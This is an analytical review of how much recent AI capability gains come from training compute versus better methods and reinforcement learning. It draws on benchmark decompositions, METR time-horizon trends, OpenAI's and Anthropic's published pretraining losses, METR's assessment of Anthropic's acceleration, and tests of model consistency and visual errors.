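Outsiders can estimate how much compute went into each of many released models, then work out how much of the difference in scores compute explains. They rely on such comparisons because they cannot retrain a model like GPT-4.5 with half the compute to see how much worse it performs.

### How the method works

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted this formula:

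ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here, *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and *C* is its training compute. The period term is the same for all models released around the same time, so it captures industry-wide progress. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models, and the remainder is specific to each model.

The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 30% to about 49%. With compute and developer held equal, the period term is 0.69 higher at the end of the study than at the start. Dividing that difference by β converts it into compute: shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

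Released models are hard to compare mainly because newer ones tend to have more compute, better text and more RL all at once, so one rarely changes without the others. Compute is also calculated from parameters and tokens together, so extra text counts as scale. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues could find only figures estimated by an outside website. Their sample is also less varied than it looks, because 770 of the models on its main leaderboard derive from just 211 base models and are assigned their base models' compute figures.

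Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which can raise a score without much extra compute. Among models from the same developer, the top tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently on MMLU-Pro as the bottom tenth. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the ratio was 186, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers targeted mathematics.

### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

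Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, according to the Shapley method, which divides the explained variation among factors. Compute, period and developer together left 47% unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45%. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Mertens and colleagues call this efficiency advantage "secret sauce", but it includes good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as any secret methods.

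Compute mattered more for the top models. The table breaks down the rise in the best score and the fall in the compute needed for a modest score, both measured in log-odds, the left side of the formula. The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% → 84.6% | 16.6% → 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
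| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The calculated gain from compute is larger than the total gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier, and that slower compute growth could therefore slow progress considerably.

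That conclusion depends heavily on GPT-4.5's compute, which they put at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues' later estimate for the largest current pretraining runs works out to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth as much. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution from compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and most of the model's puzzling −1.3 would disappear. Leaving out all 16 models whose compute figures came from the website did not change the overall pattern, but it also removed GPT-4.5 from the comparison.

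The result also depends on compute bringing the same gain at every scale. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into two groups of 61, β was 1.10 for those with less compute and 0.47 for those with more. With a β of 0.47, 5,000 times the compute would add about 1.7, or two-thirds of the gain. Shared progress would then be worth about 50 times as much compute instead of 7.5. Both figures are rough, since they come from only 61 models, but if they are about right, better methods could account for much more of the gain.

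The study also excluded reasoning models because their inference compute was unknown. It therefore treated GPT-4.5 as the frontier, although o1 came out earlier and scores higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Adding ten reasoning models lowered the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though scale was still the largest factor. The finding is best read as describing the period before developers used RL heavily.

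### Small models that overtake older large ones

In the right-hand column of the table, Nvidia's Minitron, with 4 billion parameters, scores slightly higher than Google's Flan-UL2, with 20 billion, and used a fiftieth of the training compute. Shared progress and Nvidia's own advantage contributed about equally to this improvement. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

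Both factors probably overstate how much the compute needed to train such a model from scratch has fallen. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left, and the compute figure seems to cover only the second step. Picking the smallest model above a threshold also favours models that were trained towards the test or whose compute estimates are too low. The 15% threshold is low, so the result shows little about how fast small models catch up on hard tasks.

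Qwen2 72B is another example, besides LLaMA-13B's win over GPT-3. It used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks, according to the blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, so compute cannot fully explain progress. This doesn't mean that size has stopped mattering, because developers can apply the better methods to larger models too. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models but still had the highest score in their data.

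### Whether progress has sped up

A study can also compare models by release date, without estimating their compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date, to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked the predictions for models released over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. A curve that overfits past results would do badly on this test.

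On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main releases from three large companies. On individual measures, however, some smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up suddenly.

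The ECI and the time horizon largely move together, so they are not fully independent evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success.

Release dates do not identify the cause either, because heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, as Epoch AI notes.

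WeirdML scores followed a single straight line. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted them into human working time and also found that one curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026, though language models estimated how long people would take. A better base model should help with almost any task, so if better pretraining had caused the speed-up seen elsewhere, WeirdML scores should have shown at least some speed-up too. Its absence fits better with RL as the cause, because developers have used RL to train models to work with tools and correct their code over many steps, and WeirdML's rules allow little of either.

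This explanation is tentative because there are so few early WeirdML results. Testing old and new models on the same tasks, with and without tools, would be more informative. If the new models pulled further ahead only when they had tools, that would support the explanation.

### The time-horizon trend

Kwa and colleagues originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

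Kinniment and colleagues needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the older set. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Such an error mostly cancels out of the trend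 because it affects old and new models alike. It would not cancel if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check. Errors in the analysis can also affect new models more than old ones. According to METR (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

Part of the speed-up around 2024 may come from measuring capability by task length. Between GPT-4 and early 2025, the best models went from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length. This cannot explain the pace since then, because difficulty rises steadily between 1 hour and 27 hours, and the best models covered that range in about 20 months, still doubling roughly every four months.

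Training towards the test is harder to rule out. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the older task set had few tasks of some lengths and that the task descriptions were public. Only six of the tasks taking two to four hours seem to have counted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's time horizon by training on similar contests, though the post does not show that anyone did.

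The trend also includes gains from better scaffolds, because METR picks the scaffold for each model by trying it on a small practice set. And the fast trend covers tasks whose answers a program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. This is one reason to doubt that time horizons reflect real work.

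Public models can also mislead about timing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

### Time horizons and training compute

Few studies have related horizons directly to compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* matched METR's horizons to Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that task length rose about fivefold with each tenfold increase in training compute. The fit explained 73% of the variation, but the post does not give the number of models. Using only GPT models left four data points and lowered the factor from 5 to 3.2. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for o1, o3 or several other reasoning models, so the fit provides little evidence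 about RL.

Release date predicted task length better than compute did. This would be expected if methods were also improving, since release date reflects both compute and methods. The post's author therefore warns that the factor of 5 includes an unknown contribution from better methods.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reduced this problem by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, a single slope relating compute to log horizon explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each family its own level on each benchmark. Gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Llama's developers had trained every size on the same text, so the larger models had fewer tokens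 per parameter. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share explained to 95%.

This is better evidence for an effect of scale than the comparison across companies. But it covers only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

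They also proposed a reason why horizons and compute had grown together from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and developers improve the methods by spending compute on experiments. Steady growth in compute then produces steady growth in both, which gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

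If the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues predict that a one-month horizon will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

The recent speed-up is hard to explain with this rule. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, so compute's doubling time should have nearly halved too. If compute had been growing 3.5-fold a year, it would have had to grow about 12-fold a year instead. METR was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. RL may have let developers get more capability from the same compute, at least for a while. The model also assumes that a shortage of researchers never holds back progress, so it cannot represent AI speeding up research by doing some of the work.

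### What compute alone would have achieved

Even a perfect correlation between compute and task length can overstate the effect of compute, as a rough calculation shows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, and Redwood Research uses the same figure for the growth of training compute. At those rates, methods improve tenfold in the time that compute grows tenfold. If the two together increase task length fivefold over that time, compute alone would increase it by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2.

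Compute can also cause gains indirectly, because developers use it to run the experiments that improve methods. A developer that cut all its compute would also lose these gains, but it would not get them by using more compute for a single large training run. Developers also usually give the most compute to the methods that worked best in smaller runs, which is another reason the largest models tend to have better methods. The same difficulty affects the dispute over Anthropic. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and so credits AI itself with under half of the acceleration.

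Nobody has trained a model with Llama 2's methods and 5,000 times its compute. Mertens and colleagues' formula estimates how such a model would score by assuming that compute helps old and new methods equally. Experiments give reasons to doubt this assumption, since transformers gain more from compute than LSTMs do, and many later changes were needed to keep large training runs stable. A developer with that much compute in 2023 might still have run short of new text or found that the training run kept failing.

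## What AI companies' internal records show

AI companies know many figures that outsiders have to estimate, such as how much compute a model took to train and how well its base model predicts text, but they rarely publish them. In November and December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each released some pretraining losses, and Anthropic let METR examine a large amount of unpublished data.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

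From late 2024, news reports claimed that larger pretraining runs were no longer bringing worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

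Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease mainly to reinforcement learning (RL). Until reasoning models arrived in 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new RL methods let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

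OpenAI could have applied the same RL to GPT-4.5 and gained from both the larger model and the RL. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the training tasks, the compute for experiments, which need more compute on a larger model, and the time. Anthropic was ahead in programming, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Total development costs probably still rose, as OpenAI's projected spending on research compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

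Chips were also in short supply. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. He did not expect a run of that size until 2027. If he is right, Mertens and colleagues' figure of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is far too high, which further weakens their estimate of how much compute contributed.

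GPT-5 is poor evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, because OpenAI had found that it could improve models with less compute by expanding post-training. Epoch AI expected this saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and further increases would then require as much compute as larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

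### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of the company's code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The table gives the main results and the result for a Microsoft model on the same test. The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

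| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | about 0.73 | 48% |

These small differences in loss compound because they apply to every token. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token piece of code a probability about three million times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

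In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Abilities improved enormously over that period, so thezvi credits OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. That is probably the right explanation for the gains in ability. However, pretraining methods could still have improved while loss stayed flat, because better methods let a developer reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI did choose a smaller model for GPT-5.

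Loss then fell quickly in 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) argues that this shows base models were still getting better at prediction. How much of the improvement came from scale is still unclear. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not publish.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured the change by fitting two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, going from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2's would have taken nearly seven years. Other ways of fitting the trend make the recent pace four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

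Part of the 2026 fall in loss only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which came out well before the break. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.07 a year, about three times the earlier pace. The sevenfold figure fairly describes OpenAI's successive models, but it somewhat exaggerates how much faster the company's best achievable loss was improving.

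### Why loss fell so quickly in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more detailed version of this explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years, then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research, and used its much larger stock of chips for several bigger runs in quick succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 seem to be five or six months apart, which is long enough for a large run of three or four months.

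This fits what Epoch AI predicted in 2025, before any sign of the break. It also fits Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that had not fallen behind on pretraining would have less catching up to do. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

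Better algorithms must have contributed if two years of research arrived together, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate their share. Besides the missing compute figures, the irreducible loss is unknown. As a rough illustration, suppose that the loss above this floor falls as C^−0.178, as it does under the corrected Chinchilla formula. These are the increases in compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 with no change in methods:

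| Assumed irreducible loss | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3× |
| 0.50 | 13× |
| 0.65 | 125× |

A 13-fold increase would be plausible for a company that had delayed its largest runs for two years, while a 125-fold increase would be strong evidence of better methods. The exponent comes from smaller models and ordinary text, so even the middle row is only a guide. The table does show that a small fall in loss can be a large achievement if the loss is already near its floor.

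Help from AI is the explanation that matters most for future progress, and it is the hardest to measure. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, by analogy with mathematics, where results came quickly after OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He acknowledges that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, so the analogy may not hold. A backlog of human research should eventually run out, so if loss keeps falling at the 2026 pace through 2027 without a matching rise in compute, gw's explanation will look much weaker.

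The break could also be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the researcher Toby Ord suggested. The test consists of code, and developers have trained recent models on more code, so a falling loss might reflect a narrower improvement than it seems. The test sample is also small.

Ivanov's tests of open models are some evidence against the first worry. He measured base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the three losses were strongly correlated. The choice of text made little difference to how well loss predicted general capability. But OpenAI may have changed its mixture of training data more than the developers of these models did.

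OpenAI let Microsoft run MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test, and both companies use the same tokenizer, so the losses are directly comparable. MAI-2 Base's loss of 0.819 is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model and well below GPT-4.5's. The evidence is limited, but it seems unlikely that OpenAI's models improved on this test only because they had become familiar with the company's own coding style. MAI-2 may still have benefited from more code in its training data.

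Another problem, which thezvi mentions, is that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published losses account for this. A tokenizer that splits text into longer tokens makes each token harder to predict. If the new tokens covered 5% more text on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 by the old measure, and the graph would hide real progress after GPT-4. The new tokenizer could make the flat period look flatter and the later break look sharper, but it could not create the fall in 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting loss per byte of text for comparisons across companies, as Magic already does.

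The best-supported explanation is a combination of delayed research and larger runs. It fits the timing and OpenAI's statement, and it does not depend on AI having done much of the research by early 2026. However, it still relies largely on what OpenAI says about itself, and gw presents it as the leading hypothesis rather than established fact.

### Loss and general capability

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, which they would not cross until they could monitor AI better. Kaplan's reply for Anthropic was that loss misses too much. His comparison of OpenAI's models makes the point well, and also comes close to the two-by-two table that separating the effects of size and tools would require. Here the ingredients are pretraining and RL, and the scores are from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

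| | Before large-scale reasoning RL | With reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's loss (0.904) | GPT-4o: 127 | o1: 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5's loss (0.876) | GPT-4.5: 137 | no published result |

From the same starting point, better pretraining added 10 points and RL added 15.5. The empty cell would be GPT-4.5 trained with o1's RL. Without that result, we can't tell from the record whether the two gains would have added up, overlapped or reinforced each other. GPT-4.5 may also have had newer post-training than GPT-4o, in which case pretraining accounts for less than the full 10 points.

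A limit on loss would have ruled out GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable, scoring 149 with a loss of 0.902. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to IT之家. These comparisons are strong evidence that post-training can bring large gains while prediction hardly improves. They don't show that such gains could continue indefinitely, or that o3 would have done as well with a weaker base model.

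Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect in open models. He used 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula to predict each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI. At the same loss, ECI rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

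Roughly half of recent progress in open models would then not show up in their losses. But release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better RL, longer reasoning and possibly more training towards the benchmarks. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies to closed models, particularly if a cap on loss led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

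If OpenAI's models suddenly began improving at predicting text several times as fast in 2026, as their losses suggest, general capability might have been expected to speed up too. But Techkoll reports that METR found no change in trend at that time in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, as apparently happened with the first reasoning models. OpenAI's progress may have shifted from using tokens better to predicting text better, leaving the overall pace about the same.

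METR presents this only as a possible explanation, and its notes get less review than its reports. If it is correct, the 2026 pretraining gains offset a slowdown in another source of progress. Alternatively, benchmarks may miss some of the gains from better pretraining. For example, solving open problems in mathematics is far beyond what most of the tests in the ECI measure.

OpenAI makes the stronger claim that new abilities emerge as loss falls. Its examples are fluent conversation at a loss of 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and breakthroughs in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. It expects more abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace METR estimates for 2026, OpenAI's models would enter that range two to four months after reaching 0.73. But Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be, and earlier ones were not obvious in advance either.

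The examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because the model that began solving open problems probably had more advanced RL and more inference compute than its predecessors, as well as a lower loss. GPT-4o and o3 both have losses near 0.90 but are 22 points apart on the index. A low enough loss may be necessary for some abilities but not sufficient. To test this, OpenAI would have to apply the same RL and reasoning budget to base models with different losses. It could do this internally but has not published such a test.

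Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The disagreement is mostly about using loss alone as a limit. A company could also manipulate a model's loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, but it could otherwise be as capable as its developer wanted.

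### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more information than the published losses. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August to October and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, and estimates of how efficiency had improved in pretraining and RL. They also conducted about 15 interviews and read internal surveys.

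The main finding is that Anthropic's ECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affect this estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that an earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, was about 1.7. After considering all the evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

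Compute may still have contributed to progress even though METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose compute and methods had each supplied half of the earlier pace. If compute's contribution stayed the same while the total pace rose 1.9-fold, methods' contribution would have nearly tripled, but compute would still account for about a quarter of progress. If Anthropic then stopped increasing compute, it would lose that quarter, and perhaps more if its new methods work best at larger scale.

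Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some used far less. That threshold is under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concludes that many recent gains came from algorithms and not only from compute. The small increase in compute strongly supports his conclusion for individual training runs. But the training figures exclude the compute Anthropic used for the experiments behind those algorithms, and Tadepalli thinks that compute explains much of the acceleration.

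The cause of the speed-up is less certain. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, but that other causes also played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff reported that AI made them dramatically more productive, mostly by assisting them rather than doing research on its own. METR found these reports hard to interpret. People can be wrong about how much a tool helps them, and a team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

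The rival explanation is a late boost from RL. In support of it, nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's acceleration also appears in the public ECI, and that OpenAI's came before AI agents were good enough to explain it. Each company's pace doubled once, at a different time, so the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. RL explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than its continuation, because METR also saw internal evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further.

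The shape of the trend is uncertain as well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's points and found that they also fit a jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos, a larger family of models, plus a milder acceleration to 1.63 times the earlier slope. The difference matters because a jump from a larger model would be a gain from scale that might not recur. There are too few models to tell from the public scores which description is right.

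METR names other possible errors in both directions. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where progress may be unusually fast. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR saw no sign that shortages of compute, data or ideas would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

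### What the companies kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which is why most of the key evidence is missing. METR was allowed to disclose that information had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish said publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

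Those are real reasons, but the missing evidence includes what would be most useful for separating the sources of the gains. METR saw separate records of progress in pretraining and RL, and of the compute used for each, but readers see only the overall conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about how to combine it, so access would not have removed all doubt. But outside researchers could have tested those interpretations against each other, as gw and dprkay did with the public figures.

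The companies also choose which measures to release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. These measures are useful for judging risk, but they don't show how much a given amount of compute improves a model. OpenAI published losses without the compute, model sizes or data behind them, and its graph shows almost only released models. If OpenAI did spend two years failing to scale up pretraining, the graph leaves out the abandoned runs, which would be some of the best evidence about the limits of scale.

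Even a published figure for "algorithmic progress" could mislead. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how companies calculate such figures and uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and new methods in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company would report an efficiency gain of about 3.3×.

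Some of that gain may depend on the increase in compute, since certain methods help more at larger scale. To find out, the company would have to train a model with the new methods and the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain without extra scale would be 2.5×. Davidson wants companies to publish both the original figure and this one. Companies that already test new methods on series of small models could probably estimate the gain without extra scale using little additional compute, and publishing it would reveal much less about how the methods work than describing them would.

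## Tests of the failures that remain in larger models

Loss and the ECI are averages, so both can keep improving while models still fail at particular tasks. Some failures shrink slowly with each generation. Others would remain at any scale, because the model cannot get the information it needs or because its training rewards the mistake. Few tests vary only model size. Most compare successive products, or a company's best model with its cheaper ones, so a falling error rate shows that developers can reduce a failure, but not that greater size reduced it.

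### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions cover 136 tasks, each in four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and related versions.

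Independent errors alone would produce a drop of roughly this size. A model that is wrong 3% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. To raise that to 99%, its developer would have to cut the error rate twelvefold, to 0.25%.

Weaker models were far less consistent. Each of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once, but the least consistent solved only 18.6% of them every time. That model therefore had nearly all the abilities the exam requires but didn't apply them reliably. RL is good at fixing this, because it mainly made the 20 models in Yang's comparison right more often on problems they could already solve.

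Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months. The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions probably exaggerates that progress. They kept a question only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore targets the weaknesses of those models, and newer models may have different ones. For the same reason, its error rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

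Consistency is also a problem in office work. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, to 91%, if it is equally likely to fail any question, and more attempts would help only in the second case.

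### Errors in seeing

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This would make sense if the model loses details when it converts the picture into the values it reasons with, because later reasoning can't recover them.

Letting a model work as an agent helps somewhat. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared the errors of four models with and without an agent loop, on 387 visual tasks:

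| Error | Without the loop | With the loop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 | −19% |
| Misread which way something faces | 117 | 93 | −21% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 | −23% |
| Took an overlap in the picture for contact or alignment in space | 102 | 101 | −1% |

The last kind of error would include mistakenly judging that a hand in the foreground is touching a distant tower. The loop made almost no difference to these errors, perhaps because the model misjudged the scene's depth the same way each time it processed the image.

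*StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, also found that the most common type of error was misperceiving the picture, ahead of reasoning badly about it. Some items were easy for a group of 30 adults but hard for the models, so the pictures were clear enough.

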